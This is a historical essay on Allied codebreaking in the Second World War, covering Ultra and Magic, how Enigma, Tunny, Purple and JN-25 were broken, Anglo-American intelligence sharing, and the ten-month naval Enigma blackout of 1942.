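# Allied codebreaking in the Second World War as a secret advantage

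## What were Ultra and Magic?

Ultra was the British, and later the Allied, name for the intelligence that came from reading the enemy's most important enciphered messages in the Second World War. Magic was the American name for intelligence from Japan's diplomatic messages, though writers often use it for all the Japanese messages the Americans deciphered. Operators at listening stations wrote down German, Italian and Japanese radio messages, and specialists in Britain and the United States deciphered a good part of them. Neither Germany nor Japan ever concluded that the Allies had broken its main ciphers. The American public learned of Magic soon after the war, at the congressional inquiry into Pearl Harbor, but Ultra stayed secret until the 1970s.

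### Radio, codes and keys

Armies and navies had little choice about exposing their secrets. A headquarters that stays put can send its orders down a telephone or telegraph line, and an enemy must get to the wire to tap it. A submarine in mid-Atlantic or a tank column in the desert has only radio, and a signal strong enough to reach a distant commander also reaches any stranger with a receiver in range. What the Allies could learn therefore depended first of all on where the enemy used radio. Hinsley (1992), in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, gives the case of France, where German forces kept to landlines until the end of 1943. The planners of the Normandy invasion had to judge German strength there from agents, resistance networks, captured papers and air photographs, and Ultra began to help them only in early 1944. (Harry Hinsley had worked at Bletchley Park, the centre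 of British codebreaking, and became the official historian of British wartime intelligence.)

Ultra and Magic were the part of signals intelligence that depended on reading intercepted messages. Signals intelligence also includes what a listener can learn without reading them. Bearings from two or more stations fix a transmitter's position, and the pattern of who calls whom, and how often, reveals the structure of a command.

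A sender can protect the text with a code, a cipher, or one on top of the other. To use a code, the sender looks up each word or phrase in a codebook and transmits the group of letters or figures printed beside it. A cipher replaces or rearranges single letters or figures by a rule, regardless of their meaning. The Japanese navy's main operational system, which the Americans called JN-25, combined the two. The operator took number groups from a codebook and then disguised them by adding figures from a second book. Enigma, used by the German army, navy, air force and secret service, was purely a cipher machine. It looked like a typewriter. Each keystroke sent a current through a set of wired wheels and lit a lamp under the substitute letter. The wheels moved with every keystroke, which changed the substitutions. Japan's main embassies used a cipher machine that the Americans called Purple,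 which worked in a similar way but had telephone switches instead of wheels.

Thousands of people handled such machines and books, and an enemy was bound to capture some, so secrecy depended on the key, the setting that sender and receiver shared and changed at fixed intervals. On Enigma, the key determined which wheels went into the machine, their order and position, and which letters a set of plugs swapped. On most networks it changed every day. Someone with an identical machine but no key could not read the messages. Bletchley's staff also used the word "key" for a whole network of stations that shared one series of settings, which is why historians write of the air force keys or of an army key in North Africa. Each of these keys had to be broken separately. The codebreakers could be reading one within hours while failing for months to break another used on nearly the same machine. A message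 they turned back into plain text was called a decrypt.

### What the two names covered

Hinsley defines Ultra as the product of decrypting "the more important enemy cyphers". The U.S. War Department (1943) made the same distinction in its agreement with the British. "Special Intelligence A" came from ciphers that were both important and hard to solve, and went only to a very few senior officers. "Special Intelligence B" came from lower-grade ciphers, and commanders could circulate it more widely and use it in the field. According to Benson's *A History of U.S. Communications Intelligence during World War II* (1997), the British Chiefs of Staff had listed the systems in the upper class that March: all the Enigma ciphers of the German services, secret service and attachés; the German teleprinter ciphers; two Italian systems; and, on the Japanese side, Purple, JN-25 and the military attachés'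 code. The names Ultra and Magic therefore overlap, since Purple was also central to Magic.

The word Ultra originally had a narrower meaning. The first British cover name, Boniface, suggested a well-placed spy in Germany, and Churchill kept using it throughout the war. The Royal Navy used Hydro and then Hush before adopting Ultra by mid-1941, according to ibiblio's *SRH009 Intro*. Under the British rules of 1943, Ultra was strictly a prefix on messages from the United Kingdom to commands abroad (Delhi's prefix was Sirdar). A year later, Britain and the United States both used Ultra for high-grade decrypts in general.

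The plainest definition of Magic comes from the congressional committee on Pearl Harbor. Its report of July 1946, which the American codebreaker William Friedman quoted in a lecture that NSA has released, applied the name to decoded messages between Japan and its diplomatic posts. Before Pearl Harbor, these messages contained the plans of diplomats, and only indirectly those of admirals. This distinction matters in judging what Washington knew in 1941.

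### Who read the messages

The work on Enigma began in Poland. Marian Rejewski, a mathematician in the Polish army's cipher bureau, first broke the German military machine in December 1932, with the help of documents that French intelligence had bought from a man in the German cipher office. According to a study held by DTIC, the American defence department's technical library, the Poles at their peak were breaking three-quarters of all Enigma messages. That figure is best treated as rough, because the same study wrongly describes the Poles' electromechanical search device as an electronic computer. The Germans then changed the system, and the Poles could not afford to build the equipment they needed to keep up. In July 1939, five weeks before Germany invaded Poland, they gave the British and the French their reconstructed machines and their methods.

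Britain's codebreaking agency, the Government Code and Cypher School, moved to Bletchley Park, a country estate with good railway connections, when war broke out. Its staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to nearly 7,000 by the beginning of 1944, according to History Today's *The Enigma of Ultra*. According to the same article, Bletchley succeeded because its recruits, mostly from the universities, invented methods and machinery there, and because Britain had put all its codebreaking in one place as early as the 1920s.

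The Americans had instead divided the work among several agencies. The army and the navy each ran a codebreaking service, and the coast guard, the FBI and the communications regulator each did some interception or codebreaking. The army's Signal Intelligence Service, with Friedman as its senior civilian, solved Purple in September 1940; Benson calls this the greatest achievement of prewar American codebreaking. The navy's service, OP-20-G, had about 300 people in Washington by the end of 1941 and smaller units at Pearl Harbor and in the Philippines. Both services wanted the Japanese diplomatic messages. The army had little else to work on, because an army's field transmitters are too weak to be heard across an ocean. A compromise in 1940 gave the army the even days of the month and the navy the odd ones. The services had not settled whether the date of sending or the date of receipt counted,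 and they eventually went by the date the Japanese used in numbering their messages.

Intercepting messages was much easier than reading them. According to Benson, 500 Japanese army messages were available to the Signal Intelligence Service in 1935 and 106,000 in 1940. The service had not solved or translated any of them by the time of Pearl Harbor.

### How the two efforts joined

Brigadier General George Strong made the first approach on 31 August 1940, while the United States was still neutral, when he suggested to the British Chiefs of Staff in London that the two countries share their intelligence, including codebreaking. President Roosevelt approved in October. According to NSA's *The International Agreements* (2021), four junior officers sailed for Britain in January 1941 with a working copy of the Purple machine, and at Bletchley they could go everywhere and take notes. The two naval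 officers refused to tell their own attaché in London why they had come, and left the embassy under threat of court martial.

Enigma was harder to share than Purple. The two navies reached an agreement first. In February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats had switched to a four-wheel version of Enigma that Bletchley could not read, and solving it required many more of the fast search machines called bombes. Only American industry could build enough of them, according to *Hands across the Sea*, an account of Alan Turing's wartime visit to the United States. OP-20-G had told the British that it would start on the U-boat messages in any case. In the Holden Agreement of 2 October 1942, named after the American director of naval communications, the British agreed in principle to work jointly on German naval ciphers and left the Japanese navy's ciphers to the Americans. The Codes and Ciphers Heritage Trust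 dates the first tests of American bombes to May 1943.

The British and the US Army quarreled seriously over Enigma. Early in 1943 Friedman and his colleagues had nearly finished a machine near Washington for solving Enigma, and they asked for German messages to run on it. The British refused, arguing that every additional place where people worked on Enigma was another place from which the secret could leak. The American negotiator in London had no good answer, because General Marshall, the army's chief of staff, had conceded this point in a January letter that nobody had shown the negotiator. By mid-March the War Department was studying what would happen if it broke off all exchange with the British. Lieutenant Colonel Telford Taylor, a lawyer in army intelligence, judged that neither country's chiefs would accept a break. In an April memorandum he wrote frankly that the army wanted a foothold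 in Enigma now and independence eventually.

Under the agreement of 17 May 1943, which historians usually call BRUSA, Britain and the United States promised to exchange everything they knew about the ciphers of the Axis armies, air forces and secret services. The United States took the main responsibility for Japanese military ciphers and Britain for German and Italian ones. American teams would learn to solve Enigma, but they would do it in Britain, and the head of the Government Code and Cypher School kept the final say on security. On 27 August, twenty months after the United States entered the war, Taylor cabled the War Department in Washington the first decrypt of a German army Enigma message it had received. The partnership continued after the war, and the two governments reaffirmed it in March 1946 in a treaty now called UKUSA, as NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* recounts.

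### Which ciphers were readable, and when

Allied codebreakers gained, lost and regained access to German messages key by key, so there is no single date when the Allies "broke the German codes". The dates below come from Hinsley unless the table names another source.

| Period | Enemy cipher | State |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1940 to spring 1941 | Two German air force Enigma keys, and one key of the Norwegian campaign | Readable, with little practical use |
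| From September 1940 | Purple | Readable (Benson) |
| June 1941 to January 1942 | German naval Enigma | Readable almost at once |
| From end of June 1941 | Italian machine cipher for Mediterranean shipping | Readable; 600 decrypts in July 1941, 4,000 in July 1942 |
| Mid-September to end of November 1941 | German army Enigma in North Africa | Readable, then lost |
| February to December 1942 | Enigma key of the Atlantic U-boats | Unreadable until 13 December (Codes and Ciphers Heritage Trust) |
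| From June 1942 | Main German army keys in North Africa | Readable, on average a day late |
| From end of May 1943 | Teleprinter cipher between Berlin and the command in Italy | Readable |
| From March 1944 | Teleprinter cipher between Berlin and the command in France | Readable, but not during the Normandy landings |

In the Pacific, the US Navy could read parts of JN-25 by early 1942, and the US Army made its first real progress with the Japanese army's codes in 1943.

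Popular accounts most often get the first row wrong. Bletchley produced many decrypts during the fighting in Norway and France in 1940, but Hinsley concludes that commanders could do nothing with them. Nobody had yet worked out how to send such material safely to a headquarters in the field, and few people had the experience to interpret it. He also finds "no substance" in the claims that Ultra helped in the Battle of Britain or the Blitz. Hinsley spent the war at Bletchley and had good reason to claim more for it, which makes his judgement easier to trust. He dates Ultra's contribution from the spring of 1941. In late March a few German and Italian decrypts arrived in time to make the Mediterranean fleet's victory at Matapan possible. In May the British had the full German plan for the assault on Crete beforehand. Crete still fell, but with German losses so heavy that Hinsley calls the victory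 Pyrrhic.

By then the British also knew how easily they could lose this advantage. Unlike a tank or a battleship, the ability to read the enemy's messages loses its value when he learns that it exists, because he can change the keys, the wheels or the codebook, and the codebreakers may have to start again from nothing. British officials warned commanders in the security rules attached to the 1943 agreement that if the enemy came to suspect the source, it "would probably forever be lost to our cause", and on every front at once.

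American officers believed that this had already happened on a small scale. Agents of the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime foreign intelligence agency, searched the Japanese embassy in Lisbon without telling the codebreakers. The search gave Japan reason enough, even without suspecting codebreaking, to replace the code that its military attachés used all over the world. Marshall wrote in a 1944 letter, reprinted in Papers Past's *Pearl Harbour Muddle*, that the army had lost its best source of information on events in Europe. The new code was still unbroken more than a year after the change, according to Time's *Pearl Harbor Magic Was the Word for It*.

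## How were the enemy's ciphers broken?

A lost cipher took a long time to recover because codebreakers had to work out how the system operated, which for a machine meant its internal wiring, and then find the current key before they could read anything. Polish mathematicians solved the wiring of Enigma, and Bletchley Park organized the daily search for keys much like factory work. German experts thought an enemy could do neither. *The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma* (Miller, 2019) quotes a German cryptographer who judged the system "virtually incapable of solution" if its users handled the keys correctly.

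### Inside the Enigma machine

When the operator pressed a key, current ran first to a plugboard on the front of the machine, where short cables swapped some pairs of letters. It then passed through three wheels (also called rotors) from right to left. Each wheel had 26 contacts on either side, connected by wiring that differed from wheel to wheel. At the far left, a fixed half-wheel called the reflector joined its 26 contacts in thirteen pairs and sent the current back through the wheels by a different route. The current then passed through the plugboard again and on to a lamp. The right-hand wheel moved one step with every keystroke. Once per revolution, a notch on its ring made the middle wheel move one step, and the middle wheel moved the left-hand one in the same way.

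The reflector made the machine easy to use. If O lit up Q, Q lit up O at the same setting, so the receiver could decipher a message by setting his machine like the sender's and typing in what he had received. But the reflector also meant that no letter could be enciphered as itself, because the current could not return along the wire it had come in by. Dalton and Stamp (2023), in *Classifying World War II Era Ciphers with Machine Learning*, point out that a reflector which connected a letter to itself would have caused a short circuit.

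Each network had a printed sheet with the key for every day of the month. Copeland explains in *Enigma* that the key specified the wheels, the plugs and the position of the lettered ring around each wheel. The operator then chose a starting position for his message, three letters that showed in small windows above the wheels. To tell the receiver his choice without revealing it to the enemy, he enciphered the three letters and sent them at the start of the message. This short group, called the indicator, gave the codebreakers their first way to break the cipher.

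### Why so many settings gave so little protection

From December 1938 an army operator put three wheels out of a box of five into the machine, which gave 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible orders. The three wheels could start in 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 positions. The plugboard contributed far more. With ten cables, Miller shows, there are 230,230 ways to choose the 20 letters that receive a plug. The first of these letters can pair with any of 19 others, the next free letter with any of 17, and so on down to 1, which makes 654,729,075 pairings for each choice. Multiplying the two gives 150,738,274,937,250 plugboard settings, and the whole machine had

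60 × 17,576 × 150,738,274,937,250 ≈ 1.6 × 10^20

settings. (Miller's own total is about 10^23, because he also counts the 676 positions of the two notches that mattered.) A device that tried a million settings a second would need about five million years to try them all.

A large number of keys protects a cipher only against someone who has to try them one at a time. The simplest kind of substitution cipher, where each letter always has the same substitute, has 26 factorial keys, or about 4 × 10^26, more than two million times as many as Enigma had. Yet newspaper readers solve such ciphers as puzzles, because they can find the substitute for E without knowing any of the others. Enigma had a similar weakness. Nearly all of its 10^20 settings came from the plugboard, which stayed the same throughout a message. Without the plugboard, only 60 × 17,576 = 1,054,560 arrangements of the wheels remained.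 The Poles and the British each found ways to test these arrangements more or less independently of the plugs.

### Rejewski and the Polish attack

In 1932 all the operators on a German army network used the same starting position on any given day. For each message, the operator chose three letters, typed them twice in case of poor reception, and sent the six resulting letters as an indicator. The first and fourth letters of every indicator therefore stood for the same letter, enciphered three steps apart.

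Marian Rejewski needed about sixty messages from one day to exploit this. He listed which fourth letter went with each first letter, then traced the links from letter to letter. If A led to N, and N to P, he would eventually return to A, perhaps after nine steps. The whole alphabet divided into such loops. If P₁ and P₄ are the substitutions the machine made at the first and fourth keystrokes, Rejewski's list was P₁ followed by P₄, because each substitution was its own inverse. Changing the plugs relabelled the letters in the loops but did not change the number or lengths of the loops, which depended only on the wheels.

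Rejewski still had to find the wiring. He wrote the six substitutions as equations in which the wiring of the right-hand wheel was the unknown, but he could not solve them without knowing the plug connections. Key tables for September and October 1932, from the French agent Hans-Thilo Schmidt, gave him those connections, but the equations still produced inconsistent results. He had assumed that the letters reached the wheels in the order of a typewriter keyboard, as in the commercial Enigma. When he guessed that the military version used alphabetical order instead, he was able to work out the wiring. He called Schmidt's tables the "decisive factor". Dillwyn Knox, the British codebreaker who had worked longest on Enigma, had also been stuck on the order in which the letters reached the wheels, and it was the first thing he asked the Poles about in July 1939. Copeland thinks that without the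 Poles the British might not have had the wiring until May 1940, when they captured intact machines in Norway.

With the wiring known, the Poles built replicas of the machine and a catalogue of the loop lengths for all 105,456 settings possible when there were only three wheels. The catalogue took over a year to make, but then the Poles could find a day's key in about fifteen minutes. In September 1938 the German army and air force told each operator to pick his own position for enciphering the indicator, which made the catalogue useless. But operators still typed their three letters twice, and within weeks the Poles had a new machine, the bomba. It worked like six linked Enigmas and needed three indicators with a suitable repetition, such as the two Ws in WAHWIK. Six of these machines, one for each wheel order, could search every position in two hours.

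In December, the Germans added the fourth and fifth wheels to the box. The Poles soon worked out the wiring of both, but there were now sixty possible wheel orders instead of six, more than their equipment could search. They could read messages only on days when the three old wheels were in use, about one day in ten. The Germans stopped the double typing on 1 May 1940, and the methods that depended on it failed on every army and air force network but one.

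### Cribs and the British bombe

Alan Turing, a Cambridge mathematician, had already designed a machine that used a crib instead of the indicator. A crib was a stretch of the original text that the codebreakers could guess. Military messages were full of fixed phrases, and some German outposts reported *keine besonderen Ereignisse* ("nothing to report") day after day.

The codebreakers had to work out where in the message the phrase stood. The reflector helped them because it prevented any letter from enciphering to itself. They wrote the crib under the enciphered text and ruled out any position where the same letter appeared in both lines. At a wrong position, each letter has a 25 in 26 chance of avoiding such a match, so a 20-letter crib passes this test with probability (25/26)^20, or about 0.46, and a 50-letter crib with probability 0.14. In a 200-letter message, about 83 of the 181 possible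 positions remain for a 20-letter crib, and only about 21 of 151 for a 50-letter crib.

To find the key, the codebreakers looked for loops in the crib. *Enigma and the Bombe* works through a message that began SPRUCHNUMMER X EINS ("message number one"), in which three places form a loop:

| Place in the message | 7th | 16th | 17th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the crib | N | N | S |
| Letter transmitted | R | S | R |

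Suppose the plugboard swapped R with an unknown letter, x. At the 7th place the wheels must have turned x into the letter plugged to N. At the 16th they turned that letter into the one plugged to S, and at the 17th they turned the letter plugged to S back into x. Three sets of wheels, set to those places and joined end to end, must therefore return x to itself. The test depends on only one unknown from the plugboard, x, which has just 26 possible values. A single loop is a weak test, because at a wrong position each letter has a 1 in 26 chance of coming back to itself. A wrong position rarely passes if several loops run through the same letter.

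The bombe ran this test electrically. Turing (1999) demonstrates it in *Turing's Treatise on Enigma*, a manual he wrote at Bletchley, on a 25-letter crib with five loops through the letter E. He leaves out four letters because the middle wheel might have turned while they were being typed. The bombe's wheels stepped together through every position. At each position, a current entered on one of 26 wires, each of which stood for a different guess, such as "E is plugged to X". The outputs of the loops ran back to their inputs, so the current spread to every other value for E that followed from the guess. Since E could have only one partner, a guess that led to a second value was false, and so was everything else the current reached. The current usually reached all 26 wires at a wrong position, but at the right position it could not pass from a false guess to the true one. In Turing's example,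 a current that entered at X reached every wire except L, E's actual partner. The bombe stopped when it found a pattern like this, and someone tried the setting on a replica Enigma to see whether German came out.

Gordon Welchman, another Cambridge mathematician, found a way to deduce more from each crib. The German cables had a double plug at each end, so if A went to C, then C went to A. Copeland calls this "a fatal simplification". Welchman added the diagonal board, a 26-by-26 square of terminals in which a wire joined the terminal for "P is plugged to V" to the one for "V is plugged to P". A deduction about one letter could now pass to parts of the crib that no loop connected. *Sulla decifratura di Enigma* (2020) notes that the method no longer needed loops, although they still helped.

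Turing calculated how many times a bombe would stop while searching one wheel order. His formula was 26^(4−c) × h, where c is the number of loops and h is a factor, due to the diagonal board, that shrinks as the crib links more letters. With two loops, a crib linking eight letters gives an h of 0.087 and about 59 stops, while one linking twelve gives an h of 0.0018 and about one stop. Turing judged more than five stops per wheel order hardly practical because of the hand testing, so a good crib mattered as much as a faster machine.

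By the same account, a bombe took roughly 25 minutes to test one wheel order and about 25 hours to test all sixty. The key had changed by then, so Bletchley needed many machines. Carter, in *The Turing Bombe*, counts more than 200 built during the war and puts the peak output at some 4,000 messages a day. After one successful run, Bletchley could read every message the network had sent with that day's key.

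### Careless operators and the harder naval system

The British had few codebreaking machines in 1940 and depended heavily on German carelessness. Copeland writes that they read German air force messages from 20 May because some operators did not bother to choose a new wheel position. Before enciphering the indicator, these operators left the wheels where the last message had ended or turned one wheel a few clicks. Codebreakers could therefore guess letters that were supposed to be random.

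The German navy used the same kind of machine far more carefully. From 1937 its operators disguised their indicators with a separate set of tables, and they chose three wheels from eight, which gave 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 possible wheel orders. One bombe took 25 minutes to test each order, so it would have needed 140 hours to test them all. Turing devised a way to reduce the number of wheel orders before the bombes started. Codebreakers at Bletchley called it Banburismus, after Banbury, the town where printers made the long sheets of paper it used.

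Clerks punched each message into a sheet as a row of holes and slid one sheet over another. Two messages might have begun with the right-hand wheel a few steps apart and the other wheels in the same position. If the clerks slid the sheets by that number of steps, the letters that lined up had been enciphered with the machines in the same state, so equal letters in the German produced equal letters in the cipher. Some letters are much more common than others in any language, so the holes coincided more often than they would by chance. But the excess was small, and the codebreakers needed a way to decide how strongly it showed that the sheets were correctly aligned.

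Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper that Britain kept secret for decades, sets out the method he used. It is Bayes' theorem in the form

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the theory is true ÷ probability if it is false).

Since a theory may rest on hundreds of small pieces of evidence, he took logarithms to replace the multiplication with addition. His unit was the deciban. Adding one deciban multiplies the odds by 10^(1/10), or about 1.26, and adding ten multiplies them by ten. His example was a man who died in bed in a ground-floor bedroom and whose father had died of heart failure. Using made-up statistics, he counted dying in bed as 4.3 decibans in favour of heart failure, the father's death as 3.8 and the ground-floor bedroom as 10. The odds before this evidence were 1 to 4, or −6 decibans, so the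 total came to 12.1 decibans, or about 16 to 1 in favour.

The same paper has a count of 1,000 letters of English text, which is enough for a rough version of the naval calculation. By that count, two English texts agree at about one place in 16, and two random strings at one in 26. Each coincidence therefore adds about 2.1 decibans to the score, and each failure to coincide subtracts about 0.1. Ten coincidences in an overlap of 100 letters score about 11 decibans, or odds of roughly 13 to 1. But if the messages could lie at any of fifty distances from each other, the starting odds for any one distance are about −17 decibans, so the final odds are still four to one against. The codebreakers had to combine many pairs of messages before they could be confident.

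Once the codebreakers had enough of these distances, they could tell where the right-hand wheel had pushed the middle one round. The notches on the first five wheels were all in different places, so this often identified the right-hand wheel and cut the 336 possible wheel orders to 42. Sale's *Alan Turing at Bletchley Park in World War II* quotes a verdict giving Turing the main credit for the scoring and for the other theoretical work of Hut 8, the naval Enigma section.

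The mathematical methods also depended on captured material, however. Banburismus required the tables that disguised the indicators, and Bletchley could not reconstruct those without such material. Turing's manual mentions a successful crib from a key slip taken from a German patrol boat. In the spring and early summer of 1941, the Royal Navy seized keys and other cipher papers from an armed trawler, two weather ships and the submarine U-110. From that June, Bletchley read messages quickly for months, until the Atlantic U-boats' Enigma machines received a fourth wheel.

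### Tunny and Colossus

The Germans used a teleprinter cipher, which Bletchley called Tunny, for messages between Berlin and its army commands. A teleprinter represents each letter by five signals, each either on or off. The Tunny machine generated a second stream of letters and combined it with the message signal by signal. Two equal signals gave "off" and two different ones gave "on". The receiving machine restored the text by combining the encrypted message with the same stream.

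The British broke the cipher because of one operator's mistake. In August 1941 he sent a message of about 4,000 letters, and when the receiving station asked for a repeat, he sent it again with the same settings but abbreviated some words. Adding together two messages that share a stream cancels the stream and leaves only the two texts mixed together. John Tiltman, a veteran codebreaker, separated the texts by guessing words in one and checking that they produced German in the other. He then subtracted the German from the transmission to get the stream. Over the following months, Bill Tutte used this one sample to work out that the machine had twelve wheels and how they moved, though nobody at Bletchley had ever seen the machine. Tutte's degree was in chemistry (Shiu, 2024, *The Legacy of Bletchley Park on UK Mathematics*).

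The wheel settings still changed with each message, and finding them took a great deal of counting. If the codebreakers removed the contribution of five of the wheels from the right starting positions, the remainder had slightly more "off" signals than chance would produce, which became noticeable over thousands of letters. Colossus, an electronic machine designed by the Post Office engineer Tommy Flowers, began work at Bletchley early in 1944. It read the message from paper tape at 5,000 letters a second and counted the signals for one starting position after another. The codebreakers then used the settings it found to recover the rest of the key and decipher the message.

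### Purple and JN-25

The Americans broke Purple, the Japanese diplomatic cipher machine, without captured material. Its telephone switches each held 25 fixed scrambled alphabets and moved from one to the next. The designers had split the alphabet into groups of six and twenty letters, and each letter was always replaced by one from its own group. Dalton and Stamp regard this as a major weakness. Each group's share of the letters stayed the same after encryption, so if the six were on average more common or rarer than the rest, counting the transmitted letters identified them. The six passed through only one switch, and the Americans solved them well before the twenty. They built a working copy, with the same type of telephone switch, without ever having seen an original.

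JN-25, the Japanese navy's main code, needed a different approach because it was not a machine cipher. The code groups had five figures, and so did the additives, the random numbers in the second book that disguised them. The operator added the two without carrying, so that 7 + 5 gave 2. Suppose that two messages happened to use the same additive (the numbers are invented):

| | Message 1 | Message 2 |
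|---|---|---|
| Code group | 41736 | 80253 |
| Additive | 72958 | 72958 |
| Group transmitted | 13684 | 52101 |

The codebreaker sees only the bottom row. She suspects that the first group is 41736, a common one she has seen before. She subtracts it from 13684, without borrowing, and gets 72958 as the possible additive. Subtracting that from the second message gives 80253. To guard against transmission errors, the Japanese used only code groups that were divisible by three, and 80253 is. If she had guessed 30912 instead, the additive would have been 83772 and the second message would have given 79439, which is not divisible by three. A wrong guess passes this check about one time in three, so the codebreakers lined up as many messages as they could find that used the same page of the additive book. If ten other messages all produce valid groups, the guess is very unlikely to be wrong. Shiu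 notes that the Bletchley team working on JN-25 also used Bayes' theorem to weigh its evidence, without knowing that Turing's colleagues were doing the same for Enigma.

Once the codebreakers had stripped off the additive, they had numbers whose meaning they did not yet know. They had to work out each meaning from context, such as when a number kept appearing before ships' positions or came at the end of every report. When the Japanese navy replaced only the additive book, the Americans and the British had to recover thousands of new additives but could still use the meanings they had collected. A new codebook made those meanings useless.

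## How was naval Enigma lost for ten months in 1942?

On 1 February 1942 the German submarines in the Atlantic began using an Enigma machine with four wheels, and Bletchley could no longer read their messages. It could not read them again until 13 December, and the Germans never knew that they had shut anyone out. They had also replaced a codebook for weather reports twelve days before introducing the new machine, and the codebreakers might have coped with either change alone.

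### Dönitz's fourth wheel

In the second half of 1941 the British used decrypts to steer convoys around the U-boats, and Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded them, noticed that his boats were sinking much less shipping. According to *Solving the Enigma*, an NSA history (Wilcox, 2024), he suspected that the enemy was reading his messages. The high command assured him that nobody could break Enigma, and suggested direction finding, air reconnaissance or a traitor as the explanation. Dönitz still wanted a stronger machine, but his boats had to exchange messages with the rest of the navy, so he settled for adding a wheel to the existing one.

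The new wheel was thin and fitted, with a thinner reflector, into the space the old reflector had taken up. The operator could set the wheel to any of 26 positions, but it did not turn as he typed. At one position, the wheel and the thin reflector together behaved exactly like the old reflector, so a U-boat could still communicate with a station whose machine had only three wheels.

Bletchley knew the wiring of the new fourth wheel before it officially came into use. Sale's *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma* reproduces two of the signals that revealed the wiring. On the afternoon of 17 December 1941, the U-boat command's radio station announced that it had enciphered a message wrongly and repeated the contents, a report that four destroyers had hunted U-131. Less than two hours later, another signal explained that the faulty version could be deciphered "with setting B". Someone had used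 the fourth wheel too early. The codebreakers could read the repeat, so they knew the contents of the faulty message and could use them to work out the wheel's wiring.

### Why one more wheel did so much damage

The fourth wheel could not change places with the other eight, so there were still only 336 wheel orders. But each of its 26 positions was equivalent to a different reflector, and a three-wheel bombe had to repeat its whole search for every one. Erskine, in *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)*, puts a run over sixty wheel orders at about 17 hours for the three-wheel machine and 442 hours, or 18 days, for the four-wheel one. At the same speed, a search of all 336 orders would have taken a single bombe

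336 × 17 minutes × 26 ≈ 2,475 hours,

or more than three months. Bletchley had sixteen bombes in December 1941, and four of those were out of action. The other twelve would have needed almost nine days for one key, while every German army and air force key waited. The number of false stops would also have risen 26-fold.

Banburismus, the method that had reduced the number of wheel orders to test, was no help. Erskine (2008) explains in *Captured Kriegsmarine Enigma Documents at Bletchley Park* that it needed about 300 messages a day on the three-wheel machine. With a fourth wheel it would have needed 26 times as many, or 7,800, and no four-wheel key ever carried close to that many messages.

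The bombes also needed cribs, and Hut 8 had been getting many of them from weather reports. A U-boat shortened its weather report with a codebook, to give direction finders less time to take a bearing, and then enciphered the result on Enigma. The navy's shore station deciphered the report and passed it to a meteorological centre, which broadcast the data again in a hand cipher. Bletchley had been reading that hand cipher since February 1941. Hut 8 had a copy of the codebook from the captured weather ship *München*, so it could turn the broadcast data back into the groups that the U-boat's operator had typed and use them as a crib. On 20 January 1942 the German navy issued a second edition of the codebook, and this supply of cribs stopped.

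Sale blames the blackout mainly on a shortage of machines, since there were no four-wheel bombes and too few three-wheel ones. Erskine puts more weight on the missing cribs. The way the blackout ended supports Erskine, because Hut 8 used three-wheel bombes to get back into the U-boats' key, which Bletchley called Shark, as soon as it had the new codebook.

### What the Allies could still find out

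Bletchley continued to read Dolphin, the main naval key for home waters, and from the middle of 1942 it also used Banburismus on a Mediterranean key. Neither key carried Dönitz's orders to his boats in the Atlantic. To track those boats, the Allies depended on direction finding and on studying the pattern of radio traffic. *Ultra in the Atlantic* (Bray, 1994), an edited version of the US Navy's secret history, reports that the navy had twenty direction-finding stations around the world by December 1941. Wilcox writes that these methods brought the British some real successes but were no substitute for decrypts.

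U-boats waiting in a patrol line had little reason to transmit, so the Allies had no signal to take a bearing on, and by the time a boat reported a convoy, it had already found it. The report was also only 22 letters long, by Sale's count. Decrypts had told the Admiralty where Dönitz was sending his boats, early enough to reroute a convoy.

The British had promised a four-wheel bombe by August or September 1942, but by late summer the US Navy could see that it would not be ready. On 3 September Commander Joseph Wenger of OP-20-G asked for money to build an American one, and he received approval the next day.

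### The papers from U-559

The Allies got back into Shark through a submarine in the Mediterranean, where U-boats used the same key. On 30 October 1942 British warships hunted U-559 for hours off Port Said, dropped more than a hundred depth charges and forced it to the surface, where its crew abandoned it. Lieutenant Anthony Fasson and Able Seaman Colin Grazier swam across from the destroyer *Petard*, followed by Tommy Brown, a 16-year-old canteen assistant. Fasson broke open a locked drawer in the captain's cabin, and Brown carried out three loads of papers. Fasson and Grazier were still trying to get a heavy piece of equipment out when the boat suddenly sank, and both drowned.

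The equipment was almost certainly a four-wheel Enigma. Hut 8 did not need one because it had known the wiring for ten months, but crews were still under Admiralty orders to make every effort to capture the machine. Wilcox writes at one point that the men retrieved it, but according to PBS, the submarine sank before anyone could bring it out. Brown had carried out two books that Hut 8 did need, the second edition of the weather codebook and a book for short signals such as convoy sightings. The papers did not reach Bletchley until 24 November, for reasons that Erskine could not discover. The German U-boat command listed U-559 among six boats lost in the Mediterranean in November, according to U-boat Archive's *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log*.

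The codebook gave Hut 8 cribs again. After hundreds of bombe runs, the codebreakers found that U-boats always set the fourth wheel to its neutral position for weather reports, because the shore weather stations had only three-wheel machines. A bombe could therefore test a report as an ordinary three-wheel message in 17 hours, instead of the 442 needed to search all 26 positions of the fourth wheel. Solving a report gave Hut 8 the day's wheel order, ring settings and plugboard connections, so it had to try only the 26 positions of the fourth wheel to read the day's other messages.

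On 13 December Bletchley sent the Admiralty the positions of more than a dozen U-boats from about a week earlier. (Hugh Alexander, then head of Hut 8, later dated the end of the blackout to 7 November. Erskine thinks he was remembering the date of the earliest messages that Hut 8 later managed to read.) Decrypts often came late even after 13 December. Wilcox reports a typical delay of 36 hours, and occasionally ten days.

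### March 1943 and the American bombes

On 10 March 1943 the German navy issued a third edition of the weather codebook. Hut 8 warned the Admiralty that it might be unable to read Shark for "some considerable period, perhaps extending to months", but it solved the messages of 16 March two days later, using the other book from U-559. U-boats in contact with a convoy used that book to report it in a few standard groups, again with the fourth wheel in neutral. The codebreakers often knew roughly where the convoy was, and direction finding helped to place the U-boat, so they could guess enough of the report for a very short crib. They solved Shark for 90 of the 112 days up to the end of June.

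Codebreakers can lose access to a cipher even if the enemy never discovers that they had broken it. Dönitz had some suspicion when he asked for a fourth Enigma wheel. But careful navies replace their codebooks from time to time, and the German navy did so in January 1942 and March 1943 without knowing how Hut 8 was using the old editions. Keeping Ultra secret could not prevent such ordinary precautions. The British regained access because the Germans took these precautions incompletely. They kept the new machine compatible with the old one and continued to use the short-signal book after U-559 sank with a copy on board.

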